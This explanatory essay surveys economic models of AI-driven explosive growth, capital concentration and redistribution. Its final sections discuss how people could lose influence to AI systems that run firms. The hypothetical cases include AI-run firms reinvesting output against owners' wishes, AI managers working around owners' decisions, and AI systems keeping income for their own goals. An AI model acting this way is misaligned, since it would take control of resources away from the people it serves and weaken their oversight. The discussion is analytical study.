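Machines no longer run short of workers, so growth doesn't slow down as they multiply. Better technology then makes growth accelerate. Aghion and colleagues give a formula for this case, which with depreciation subtracted is:

growth of output = g + s × A − δ

Here g is the growth rate of technology, s is the fraction of output that people invest, A is what a machine produces in a year relative to its own value, and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out. If A starts at 0.5 and rises by 2% a year, output initially grows by 7% a year. Growth reaches 17% after 35 years and 37% after 70. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion, in which growth rises without limit but output remains finite at every date.

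Scarce land would turn the acceleration into fast but steady growth. In Trammell and Korinek's model, the long-run growth rate is the growth rate of technology divided by the share of income that goes to natural resources. If technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 20% a year when that share is 5%, and by 10% when it is 10%. The share is currently below 5%, but could rise if land or minerals became harder to replace.

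Full automation might also arrive without any sudden advance in AI. If a machine that can replace any worker costs $10 million a year, nobody will use it while workers earn $60,000. But if wages grow by 2% a year and the machine never gets cheaper, it becomes worthwhile after about 260 years. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect rapid growth and a collapsing labor share eventually, if such machines are possible.

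### When machines do the research

Suppose instead that people still make the goods but machines do all the research. Better technology raises output, which pays for more machines, which do more research. Whether growth explodes depends on how much each round of this loop adds to the next.

At the estimate of one third, the loop makes growth faster but not explosive, because each round adds only a third as much as the one before. A doubling of the workforce used to bring a third of a doubling in technology. With the loop, it brings a third, plus a ninth, plus a twenty-seventh and so on, which adds up to half a doubling. If the workforce grows by 3% a year, technology improves by 1.5% a year instead of 1%.

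If λ ÷ β is above one, each round is larger than the one before. Technology might double in 20 years, then in 10, then in 5, so infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type II explosion. They get it by assuming that AI does all research and that ideas become harder to find only slowly (λ is one and β is below one). No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so something outside the model would have to stop the process earlier.

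Partial automation of research has a weaker effect. If tasks are complements and machines take over some of them once, technology reaches a higher level, but its long-run growth rate usually stays the same because human researchers still limit progress. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, exponential growth can become permanently faster, because the same number of researchers can concentrate on ever fewer tasks as long as capital grows fast enough to do the rest.

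The estimate of one third may be too low for AI research. Trammell and Korinek derive a value of about five for computer chips and above one for software, where the computation needed for a given ability has roughly halved every year. These figures ignore what chips and software gained from progress in other fields, so they may be too high. Developers could also copy the best AI researcher, whereas expanding human research has meant recruiting less able people. One estimate that corrects for this raises the ratio for the economy to three fifths.

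Other features of research could keep growth down even if machines did all of it:

- Some experiments have to happen one after another, so a thousand times as many researchers may not be much faster.
- Researchers may need data from real factories, hospitals and households, which accumulate only as fast as the economy grows.
- If inventions replace each other too quickly, companies earn too little from each one to pay for the next.

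Even if the loop eventually fades, its start could be dramatic. Trammell and Korinek calculate that with software as efficient as the brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could have run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world.

### When machines do both

Automating goods and research together makes an explosion much easier to reach. A doubling of technology raises output, people invest part of the gain in machines, and these produce still more output as well as more research. In Trammell and Korinek's version with an elasticity of substitution of one, output becomes infinite in finite time if:

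ξ ÷ (1 − α) > β

Here α is the weight of machines in production and ξ is their weight in research. The next table applies this condition with λ ÷ β estimated at one third.

| Machines' share of production | Share of research that machines must do for an explosion |
|---|---|
| 33%, roughly today's capital share | impossible |
| 67% | practically all |
| 80% | more than 60% |
| 95% | more than 15% |

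Erdil and Besiroglu found nearly the same threshold in 2023. If machines do all research, they need a share of at least 68% in production for growth to explode. Explosive growth therefore doesn't require AI to do everything, at least when tasks can replace each other this easily.

With stronger bottlenecks, growth explodes only if automation keeps advancing. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network of sectors, such as software and hardware, in which progress in one helps the others. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, output becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of research in other sectors. Bottlenecks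 don't prevent this if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation also ends in an explosion, but only shortly before 2060.

Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone would probably leave labor with a positive share of income, even if it made growth explode, because the economy would still need people to make goods. Automating the production of goods would push labor's share toward zero, even if scarce land kept growth steady. A growth explosion is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for people to lose their role as workers, though it would give them less time to respond.

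### Why Restrepo's economy doesn't explode

In Restrepo's model, AI does all essential work in production and research, yet growth settles at a constant rate. The reason is that compute grows at a fixed rate, whatever happens to the rest of the economy:

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1 ÷ β)

If compute grows by 30% a year and β is 3, output grows by 40%. The extra 10 points come from research, which also uses compute. But in this model, extra output isn't spent on more chips, and better technology doesn't make the supply of chips grow faster, so growth doesn't speed itself up. Restrepo acknowledges that growth would explode only if compute did.

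If people instead invested a constant fraction of output in compute, chips would behave like the machines in Trammell and Korinek's model, and growth would explode. A fixed growth rate for compute is more plausible for a while than forever. Spending on computers and related equipment was less than 2% of US GDP in 2024, so it can outgrow the economy for some time, but eventually the budget for chips depends on output. Restrepo's result is best read as ruling out an automatic explosion, since 40% growth exceeds Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold.

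### The debate since 2023

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. One of their arguments doesn't depend on technological progress. At the hardware prices of the time, giving an AI worker as much computing power as a human brain would cost about $15,000. If each AI worker were as productive as an average American, investing 20% of output would expand the AI workforce fast enough for the economy to grow 30% a year.

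They considered nine objections, including regulation, scarce inputs and a preference for human-made goods. They thought regulation could prevent explosive growth, but only with lasting coordination between countries. They found many of the other objections too vague, because critics named a bottleneck without calculating how much growth it would still allow.

Economists have since made several of these objections more precise. Jones and Tonetti did so for bottleneck tasks, and Benjamin Jones (2025), a different Jones, models how far AI can speed up research in a given field. In his model, the speedup depends on the share of research tasks AI does, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Explosive growth has also become a more ordinary subject in economics, with the *Annual Review of Economics* publishing Trammell and Korinek's survey in 2026.

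Much of the newest work examines the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticizes the usual model for treating better AI simply as more researchers, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outperform a leading AI researcher. The paper instead separates the share of research tasks AI can do from how much research AI produces per unit of compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that a shortage of training data or of compute for experiments could slow software progress.

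*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) raises a more basic difficulty. Output can become infinite by a fixed date only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly toward zero. In the example where doublings take 20, 10 and 5 years, the eleventh would have to take about a week. If each new generation of AI takes at least six months, progress can still be faster than exponential, but it cannot become infinite in finite time. This limit weakens the prediction of a singularity much more than the prediction of very fast growth.

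Economic data don't yet show whether AI will make growth explode. In the September 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek found that growth wasn't rising and that computers' share of capital wasn't growing rapidly. But there would be little warning in such data of an explosion that starts in AI research.

### Who makes the decisions?

Growth models need some rule for how much output goes into new machines and research. The rules are usually simple:

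- Aghion and colleagues assume that a fixed fraction of output becomes new capital.
- Erdil and Besiroglu also fix the fraction of investment that goes to AI.
- Trammell and Korinek use a fixed saving rate or an investor who weighs consumption today against consumption later. They show that such an investor would normally not save so little as to stop the acceleration.
- Restrepo assumes competitive markets that maximize output. A fixed rule, or a planner who maximizes welfare, divides compute between production and research.
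- Davidson and colleagues let higher output finance more research.
- Korinek and Suh have a single representative household that owns all the machines.

All of these models treat machines simply as capital, so they can show how much owners could receive, but not whether AI systems or managers divert output from those owners. The equations don't distinguish output that owners choose to reinvest from output that someone else keeps.

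In the all-machine economy without technological progress, output grows by 5% a year if owners invest 20% of it and consume the rest. If AI-run firms instead reinvested 90% against the owners' wishes and paid out only 10%, growth would rise to 40%, just as it would if the owners became very patient. The owners' consumption would first fall to an eighth of its previous level, but after about seven years it would exceed what it would have been at 5% growth. From then on, they would have higher living standards, although they would no longer decide how most of the output was used. If the firms paid out nothing, growth would rise to 45%.

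Some models drop the assumption of a single household but still leave owners in control. Trammell and Korinek cite work in which retired people hold most of the capital, which changes how much the economy saves. In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), competing firms choose research projects for profit. When AI speeds up innovation, each invention earns money for a shorter time, so firms may pursue smaller advances than a planner would choose. Private profit then conflicts with public benefit, but the profit still goes to the firms' owners.

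The closest alternatives come from welfare economics rather than growth theory. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) cites two 2026 papers by Perrier in which AI systems can be tools, delegates, strategic actors or manipulators of people's choices. These roles affect whether a market outcome is good for people, even in a competitive market. To connect these roles with explosive growth, a model would also need to explain how much output AI systems or managers could keep, and whether owners could still take it back after the machine economy had doubled ten times.

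## Who would own the output of an automated economy?

If wages shrink to a tiny part of national income, people would live on what they own or what others give them. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that ownership would then become ever more concentrated. They start from Piketty's claim that, without redistribution or a shock such as a war, inequality tends to grow across generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

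In the past, capital needed workers. Trammell and Patel compare that kind of capital to wells in a desert. Suppose ten wells earn $100 a day each. If the owners dig ten more and the price of water falls by 70%, each well earns $30, and the owners' total income drops from $1,000 to $600. The people who buy water gain. Similarly, as owners added machines, each machine earned less and wages rose. Robots that need no workers remove this limit on owners' income, because twice as many robots can earn twice as much.

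### Two fortunes

Suppose two families live entirely on capital income. One starts with $1 million, earns 8% a year and reinvests half of that, so its fortune grows by 4% a year. The other starts with $10 million, earns 10% and reinvests four fifths, so its fortune grows by 8%.

| Years | Smaller fortune | Larger fortune | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $10 million | 10 |
| 50 | $7.1 million | $469 million | 66 |
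| 100 | $51 million | $22 billion | 436 |

The first family keeps getting richer, but its share of the total falls almost to zero. If both families earned the same return and reinvested the same fraction, the ratio would stay at ten.

Trammell and Patel expect both differences to persist. The rich have historically saved more, and some of the best investments are open only to large investors. In the US, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, partly because outsiders find it hard to value a firm whose main asset is secret technology. AI could reverse this trend if it made such firms easier to value or small savings easier to pool.

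Today, people without capital can still catch up. A young person can save out of wages, and a poor country can import machines that make its workers more productive. Neither would work if nobody needed workers. A family that spent its fortune could then never rebuild it, so Trammell and Patel expect more of the rich to put their wealth in trusts that limit what heirs can spend. Charitable foundations could grow too. US law generally requires them to spend 5% of their assets a year, but that would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

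### Who owns capital now

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from zero, where everyone has the same amount, to one, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital paid the same return, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

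They expect the actual figure to be higher still. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. Company shares should gain much more from automation, and in 2023 US households owned them in these proportions:

| Households, by wealth | Share of all household-owned stock | Holding compared with the average household |
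|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 54% | 54 times |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 times |
| Next 40% | 6% | 0.15 times |
| Bottom 50% | 1% | 0.02 times |

If all national income followed this pattern, the poorer half would receive 1% of it. If they receive 15% today, the economy would have to grow 15-fold before they were as well off as they are now. That would take about ten years at 30% annual growth, or 137 years at 2%.

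Share ownership has become more important since then. In the second quarter of 2026, shares made up 48.2% of the financial assets of US households and nonprofits, according to Federal Reserve data in Market Realist's *Felix Nikolas Prehn* (2026). Ehsan's *American Households Own More of the Stock Market Than at Any Time* (2026) reports the highest level of household stock ownership since the late 1990s. But these are totals, and rising share prices can increase them without adding any shareholders. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stock.

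Stakes in AI companies have been harder still to get. Trammell and Patel complained that the sultan of Oman could invest directly in the AI developer xAI, while ordinary retirement savers could not. Bramwell (2026), in *AI Giants May Soon Enter Your Retirement Portfolio. Should You Worry?*, writes that the expected stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic could give retirement savers a stake in the boom but also expose them to large losses. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web* (2026) adds that people who own no AI shares would also bear some of the risk of a downturn.

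Pritchard (2026) reports in *Who Owns ChatGPT?* that Microsoft holds 27% of OpenAI and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26%. Anyone with a broad index fund therefore already owns a little of OpenAI through Microsoft. But even if US households owned all of Microsoft, in the same proportions as they own other stock, the poorer half would hold only about 0.3% of OpenAI this way.

### The case for a global capital tax

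Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital or capital income is "essentially the only way" to keep inequality from becoming extreme. In the example of the two families, a yearly tax of 3.7% on the larger fortune would keep the ratio at ten if that family kept saving as before.

They concede that the tax would slow growth more than it would today, because an automated economy grows as fast as people reinvest. A flat tax on consumption, paid out equally, would avoid this and narrow the gap in what people can spend, but ownership of capital would still become more concentrated. Taxes on land and other natural resources can't raise more than these resources earn, which is still a small part of income. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about taxing large inheritances, since people seem to care less about their heirs' money than about their own future spending.

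The tax has to be global because investors can build the next machine somewhere else. Suppose two countries have equal amounts of capital, one raises its tax, and investors put all their returns from both countries into the other. The low-tax country has twice as much capital as its rival after about eight years at a return of 5% a year, or after seven months at 100%. It might eventually outgrow all the countries that wanted to punish it. Trammell and Patel have what they call a tenuous hope that AI will help governments monitor each other and keep their promises.

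### When a capital tax falls on workers

Albrecht replied in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that such a tax would hurt workers as long as the economy still needs them. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they respond to the tax by investing less, until machines are scarce enough to yield that return again. Workers then have fewer machines to work with.

The simple economy from the discussion of growth, where output = capital^(1/3) × labor^(2/3), shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there is one unit of labor, 5% of capital wears out each year, and savers demand a 5% return after tax. The government then takes half of the return left after replacing worn-out capital.

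| | No tax | 50% tax |
|---|---|---|
| Return before tax | 5% | 10% |
| Return after tax | 5% | 5% |
| Capital | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Output | 1.83 | 1.49 |
| Wages | 1.22 | 0.99 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 0.17 |

Wages fall by 18%. Even if workers received all of the revenue, they would have 1.16 instead of 1.22. Albrecht points out that the more easily machines can replace people, the more investment falls. International coordination doesn't solve this problem, because savers who can't move their money abroad can still spend it.

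The result assumes that savers won't accept less than a fixed return. If they accept somewhat less, as in the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, owners bear part of the tax. The objection also weakens as labor becomes less important. If machines did all the work, making them scarcer wouldn't raise what each one produces. The tax would then reduce owners' returns and slow growth, but there would be hardly any wages left to lower. The same tax could therefore hurt workers in the 2030s and later become their main source of income.

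### Is a labor share of zero a knife-edge case?

Albrecht also doubts that the labor share would fall to zero. He thinks that would happen only if capital and labor were perfect substitutes, which he says would make labor worthless, or if capital grew without bound. He calls the outcome a knife-edge, meaning that a small change in the assumptions makes it disappear. He reports that Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy, reached basically the same conclusion.

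Labor still has value when machines can perfectly substitute for it. In the order economy based on Restrepo's model, people keep earning 0.8 orders a day after machines can do both tasks. Their share of income falls toward zero only because compute grows.

Albrecht argues that capital would keep growing only if investors earned a return that covers their impatience, physical wear and obsolescence. He considers it plausible that AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year. With 3% added for impatience, the required return would be 33% a year. New investment would have to earn that return forever, however many machines already exist.

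Trammell's formula from the discussion of comparative advantage can test how demanding this is. Let A be what a machine working without people produces in a year, as a fraction of its price. Output is then A × (√capital + √labor)², and people stop adding machines when the return falls to the hurdle. At that point:

labor share = 1 − A ÷ hurdle

If A is at least as high as the hurdle, investment never stops and the share approaches zero.

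| Yearly output of a machine without people (A) | Final labor share, 8% hurdle | Final labor share, 33% hurdle |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38% | 85% |
| 20% | 0% | 39% |
| 30% | 0% | 9% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% |

Obsolescence makes a large difference, as Albrecht says. But here every value of A above the hurdle gives a labor share of zero, so the result doesn't depend on A taking one exact value. Just below the hurdle the share is already small, and a labor share of 9% would leave people almost as dependent on ownership as a share of zero.

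The progress that makes machines obsolete also makes their replacements cheaper. Suppose a machine costs $100, wears out by 5% a year, and its owner wants a 3% annual return. The machine has to earn $8 a year to be worth buying. If new models do the same work for 25% less each year, it has to earn $33, because it also loses value as they get cheaper. After five years, however, an equivalent machine costs only $24 and has to earn less than $8. Fast progress may therefore delay investment by a few years, but it eventually lowers the earnings needed to justify it.

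Restrepo concludes that the labor share falls to zero even when tasks are complements, provided that AI can do every bottleneck task and compute grows without limit. The dispute is mainly about these two premises. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Why Humans Are Probably Not Headed for the Glue Factory* objects that the argument depends almost entirely on the phrase "perfect substitute", which hides differences between tasks, industries and workers. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* makes the same objection to "without limit". If land or energy eventually stops the growth of compute, the labor share stays above zero. Much of the remaining income would then go to the owners of land and energy, so ownership would matter at least as much.

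Krier expects people and AI to keep working together until four things have happened: people only get in the way, compute is highly abundant, the bottlenecks have disappeared and nobody wants anything made by humans. These demanding conditions describe a world in which people have no work, but the labor share can approach zero much earlier. In the order economy, everyone still has a job when the labor share reaches 0.8%.

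Krier's other objection, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Dos Capital*, is stronger. Krier says that forecasts like this one combine several assumptions, each of which could change the result, so they rarely justify decisive action now. The objection counts more against the claim that only one tax can work than against the prediction of a low labor share.

### Sharing the income

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, September 2026) uses a model to compare the proposed remedies. In the model, production needs both physical machines and thinking, which people or AI can supply. Once AI can do all the thinking, software is abundant and hardware becomes the bottleneck. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of compute, robots and other machines, and hardly any to the owners of AI software.

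| Policy | Long-run effect after full automation |
|---|---|
| Universal basic capital: everyone owns a share of the machines | Ownership and income become more equal |
| Tax on capital or compute, paid out equally | Income becomes more equal, ownership doesn't |
| Permits to build compute and robots, proceeds paid out equally | The same, but harder to evade |
| Tax on consumption, land or energy, paid out equally | Income becomes somewhat more equal |
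| Tax on the use of AI models ("token tax"), paid out equally | Almost none |

Basic capital and a capital tax can produce the same incomes at first. Suppose ten of 100 people own all the machines, which earn 1,000 a year. A 30% tax paid out equally gives everyone 3 and leaves each owner with 73. A public fund that owned 30% of the machines would do the same. If the economy grows tenfold, the fund's payments grow with it, but a basic income grows only if the government keeps raising it. Owners would have a reason to lobby against those increases. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell their basic capital, or ownership would concentrate again.

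Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports a survey in which 69% of respondents favored making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public wealth fund.

The model leaves out much of what Trammell, Patel and Albrecht disagree about. Without a policy, inequality in the ownership of each kind of capital stays constant in the model, but Trammell and Patel expect it to keep growing. Growiec and colleagues also deliberately leave savers' preferences unspecified, so they can't say how much investment a tax would discourage.

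If output per person grew 100-fold, though, paying out 1% of it equally would give everyone today's average income. Collecting that 1% requires a government that still answers to people who no longer do useful work. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive because people would keep some power to disrupt society even without the power to strike. A commenter on their essay replies that such disruption would threaten other people more than it would threaten a state that runs on machines. The comment matches objections that thezvi attributes to Kulveit.

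### Few owners, or few human owners?

These proposals mostly address one of two outcomes that are easy to confuse. Consider two societies of 100 people, each with an output of 1,000:

| | A few people own nearly everything | AI systems keep most of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Ten richest people receive | 990 | 10 |
| Other 90 people receive | 10 | 90 |
| AI systems keep | 0 | 900 |
| People's share of output | 100% | 10% |

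In the second society everyone receives exactly 1, so its Gini coefficient is zero. It would look ideal in inequality statistics, although people have lost nine tenths of the economy.

Trammell and Patel write about the first outcome, and thezvi lists people's continued ownership of capital among their unstated assumptions. Kulveit and colleagues stress the second. According to the comment on the essay, people's share of capital will fall to roughly zero, because new forms of capital will appear quickly and AI systems will know more about them than human investors do.

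Growiec and colleagues allow for the possibility that both people and AI systems could own capital. Their model includes a variable for the fraction of capital that a country's people don't own. Domestic inequality is the same whether foreigners or AI systems receive the income from that capital. In their "dual" economy, AI systems accumulate machines alongside people, and the human share of the economy shrinks toward zero, though inequality among people may decline. Their comparison of policies, however, assumes that AI does not take over the economy.

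A remedy for the first outcome can make the second one worse. Growiec and colleagues cite work by Korinek and Lockwood that favors consumption taxes while the labor share is falling, but finds that these taxes may fail once AI uses a large part of output for purposes other than human consumption. In the second society, a consumption tax would apply only to the 100 that people receive. AI systems could reinvest the other 900 untaxed, and their share of the economy would grow faster than before.

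## Can people own the economy and still lose influence over it?

Shareholders have a claim on a company's profits but usually don't know what its managers decide from day to day. Economists tend to see little harm in this as long as customers get what they want and shareholders receive their dividends. Kulveit and colleagues are more worried, because AI systems could come to manage most of the economy.

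### Consumer sovereignty

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that consumption is "the sole end and purpose of all production". In his 1936 book *Economists and the Public*, the economist William Hutt popularized the term consumer sovereignty for the related principle that consumers' choices determine what firms produce. If customers can shop elsewhere, a bakery has to bake bread they like, whether it belongs to a family, its workers or a pension fund, and whether a person or a computer runs it. Welfare economists therefore pay more attention to what firms produce than to who controls them.

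The first welfare theorem states that in a competitive economy, no other feasible arrangement would make anyone better off without making somebody else worse off. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, lists the conditions for this result: markets cover everything people care about, buyers and sellers take prices as given, people always want a little more of something, and nobody's choices affect others except through the market.

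To prove this, suppose another arrangement made Anna better off and nobody worse off. Anna's new basket of goods must cost more than she can spend, or she would already have bought it. Everybody else's new basket must cost at least as much as they spend now, or they could have bought it and had money left for something better. Together, the new baskets would cost more than the economy's entire output is worth. But competitive firms already choose the most valuable output they can produce, so the economy can't supply those baskets.

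The theorem holds for any distribution of income, so an economy in which one family owns everything can be efficient. It also takes preferences as given, so the market satisfies people's wants but doesn't shape them. Perrier points out that it also assumes that the people who choose are the ones whose welfare counts, and that machines are only tools. AI systems that buy on people's behalf or influence what they want don't fit these assumptions.

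### Output grows tenfold, consumption almost threefold

US consumer spending has been fairly stable at around 70% of GDP, which Kulveit and colleagues cite as evidence that human wants drive most demand. In the scenario they call relative disempowerment, almost all economic activity might eventually serve AI operations, such as huge computing facilities used for "human-irrelevant goals". In a growth model, the same facilities would be an investment that owners make to consume more later.

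Suppose output grows tenfold while the part that people consume falls from 70% to 20%:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Human consumption | 70 | 200 |
| Everything else | 30 | 800 |

People consume almost three times as much as before. Whether they have lost influence depends on who directs the other 800.

If households own the firms and reinvest the 800 by choice, they can change their minds and raise consumption from 200 back to 700, or 70% of output. In that case, consumption is 20% of output only because households are patient. But if the AI systems that run the firms would find ways around a decision to consume more, people have lost control of most of the economy, even if they own every share in the firms.

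Owners couldn't shift production from AI to human needs overnight, since a chip factory can't make food. Kulveit and colleagues warn that an economy could specialize so much in AI that it stops maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains people need. The longer owners wait, the more expensive the shift may become.

Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, model an even more extreme case, in which people own nothing. A single AI entity owns all the capital and decides how to use it. It spends part of its resources on its own goals and reinvests the rest, and people live entirely on a tax on what it has left after its own spending. With numbers close to theirs, capital of 100 produces 25 a year, and the AI spends 5 on its own goals:

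| Use of the yearly output of 25 | 4% tax | 11% tax |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's own goals | 5 | 5 |
| Human consumption | 4.8 | 13.2 |
| Reinvestment | 15.2 | 6.8 |

With the lower tax, people receive 19% of output, much as in the earlier example. Korinek and Lockwood find that this tax is best for people if they discount the future by 4% a year. If people strongly dislike large differences between present and future consumption, the best tax is about 11%. With the 11% tax, people start with almost three times as much, but after about 13 years they have less than they would with the lower tax, because capital grows by 7% a year instead of 15%.

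In the model, people who own nothing could still choose between consumption and growth, as long as they control the tax. The AI entity doesn't lobby against the tax, hide its capital or even change its spending plans, so the model assumes people keep the political influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

Korinek and Lockwood add that the AI entity could also stand for a few very rich people who already have nearly everything they want and reinvest most of their income. Such an economy would have human owners, but everyone else would depend on the tax just as much.

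### Can owners check what AI managers do?

Owners lost much of their direct control long before AI. In 1932, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described how ownership of large US companies had spread across so many shareholders that managers could run the companies largely as they liked. Shareholders have still done well overall since then, helped by audits, takeovers and courts. It is unclear whether these checks would work when the managers are AI systems that make far more decisions than people can follow.

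Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that they would work badly. In their model, the cost of having AI do a task falls as computing improves, but the cost of checking the result falls much less because checking takes human time and experience. Human verification then becomes the scarce input.

Suppose it costs $1 to have an AI agent negotiate a supply contract and $50 to have a person check it. If 2% of the contracts contain a mistake that costs the firm $1,000, skipping the checks costs the firm an average of $20 per contract, so it saves $30 by not checking. But if each mistake also costs other people $2,000, the total harm averages $60 per contract, which is more than the $50 check, so society would be better off with the checks. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to face this choice and deploy AI without verifying its work.

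Verification could also become harder to get as AI takes over the routine work that gives beginners their experience. Meanwhile, experts turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. Firms could ask a second AI to check the first, but this gives false confidence if both miss the same errors. Catalini and colleagues call the possible result a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output soars but much of it meets targets without giving people what they wanted.

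Delegating to several AI systems in a row adds to the difficulty. A household might let an AI adviser choose an investment fund, and the fund might let another AI choose which managers to support. Perrier measures how far the last system's objective departs from the household's welfare by adding up the departures at each step. If the adviser slightly favors funds with high fees and the fund slightly favors firms that never pay dividends, the household loses from both. Departures in opposite directions could partly cancel out.

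Owners don't have to understand every contract to notice a missing dividend, and they can move their money to a competing manager. In the tenfold economy, people can verify that they received 200, but it's harder to check whether the 800 was invested well. A wasteful investment and a brilliant one may look the same until the returns come in, and an AI manager could always propose waiting for the next round.

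The evidence for a general loss of control is still weak. Catalini and colleagues present a theory, and they note that early commercial AI spread mainly where people could check the output within seconds, as with chat, images and short pieces of code. This suggests that verification costs affect how firms use AI, but also that many customers held back when they couldn't check the output, rather than delegating recklessly. The theory predicts that competition will wear down this caution as agents take on longer tasks.

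### Who decides what people want?

Even if owners could direct every firm, AI might influence what they ask for. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that producers use advertising and salesmanship to create the wants they then satisfy, which he called the dependence effect. If a company creates the desire for its own breakfast cereal, higher sales are poor evidence that people are better off.

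Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that people learn all their wants from others, except a few basic ones such as food and shelter. Nobody is born wanting novels or symphonies, but that doesn't make them unimportant. Hayek accepted that producers try to shape tastes, but argued that no single producer can determine what people want, because each competes with other producers and with everything else that influences a person.

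Hayek's reply is convincing for cereal, but it would be less convincing if most people relied on one of a few AI assistants to read their messages, suggest what to buy and place the orders. Most of the competing influences Hayek had in mind might then reach a person only through the assistant. Ruan worries that AI could become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create or narrow, so that economists could learn less about people's welfare from their purchases. In the tenfold economy, people might make every purchase in the 200 voluntarily, even though an AI had chosen most of the options they considered.

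Conventional advertising seems to affect purchases only modestly. In a 2021 study of television advertising for 288 consumer brands, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman found small effects on sales and estimated that more than 80% of the brands would lose money on additional advertising. This supports Hayek, but television can't hold a conversation or adapt to each viewer, so the result may not apply to AI assistants. Ruan and Perrier offer a conceptual argument, without data on how assistants affect people's purchases. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that people still make most economic decisions, although algorithms already trade, recommend products and manage logistics.

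### Could AI systems have income of their own?

People could also own less of the economy than they think. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems might "effectively own themselves". Such a system might rent computing power, sell its services and use the proceeds to expand.

An AI could control wealth whether or not the law recognized it as an owner. A company can already keep its profits instead of paying them out, and an AI that runs such a company controls the money as long as nobody replaces it.

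AI systems could come to own much of the economy from a small start if they saved more than people did. Suppose all capital earns 20% a year, people reinvest half of their returns, and AI systems reinvest everything. If AI systems begin with 0.1% of all capital, they own half of it after about 80 years. In the interview with Imas and Trammell, Patel raised the possibility that some people or AI systems might value accumulating wealth for its own sake. Such people's share of capital would grow in the same way, but their wealth would still have a human owner whom a government could tax or a court could question.

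This is the most speculative of the ways to lose control. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe an emerging layer of the economy in which AI agents trade with one another at a scale and speed beyond direct human oversight. They expect it to arise unplanned and mix freely with the human economy, unless people design it differently. But agents that trade don't necessarily keep the proceeds. A trading algorithm can handle billions of dollars a day while all the profit belongs to the bank that runs it.

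If the welfare of AI systems mattered, output they kept for themselves might not be a pure loss. Korinek and Lockwood give AI welfare no weight. Perrier treats its weight as an assumption that economists should state before they judge an outcome, and doesn't claim that any current AI system has welfare.

### Why does influence matter if people get what they want?

A welfare economist could object that influence isn't worth protecting for its own sake. Most people have very little influence over the economy today and don't seem to miss it, just as patients care more about having a competent surgeon than about having a say in surgery. Human control may also be expensive. If a country kept people in charge of every decision and its output therefore reached only 150 instead of 1,000, they would consume 105 at the old share of 70%, compared with 200 in the tenfold economy.

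One reply is that influence protects future welfare. Suppose people without influence have a 2% chance each year of losing their income for good. After 50 years, the chance that they still have it is about 36%. A welfare economist would count that risk too, so part of the disagreement is about how large the risk is.

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that the risk is large, because the people affected usually have to extract social contracts from the powerful, and contracts that AI companies offer in advance will not work. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe a similar argument about the Industrial Revolution. Industry made it profitable to educate workers and bring them together in cities, which also made it easier for them to strike and demand the vote. If these conditions disappear, democracy might too.

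Trammell and Ho think this view may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country supports many people who do little paid work, especially the elderly. Such payments could continue indefinitely if everyone with money expected the others to enforce the rules, much as taxpayers today fund the courts that punish tax evasion. The comparison with pensions is only partly reassuring, because today's workers expect to grow old themselves and can still strike.

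Trammell and Ho rank plans for sharing the income from automation by how much control over capital they give people:

| Plan | What people control |
|---|---|
| Voluntary giving by the rich | Nothing |
| Universal basic income | Their votes for politicians who tax and regulate firms |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The same votes, which also affect how the state acts as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own, wherever the firms move |
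| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Machines that they can personally direct, shut down or destroy |

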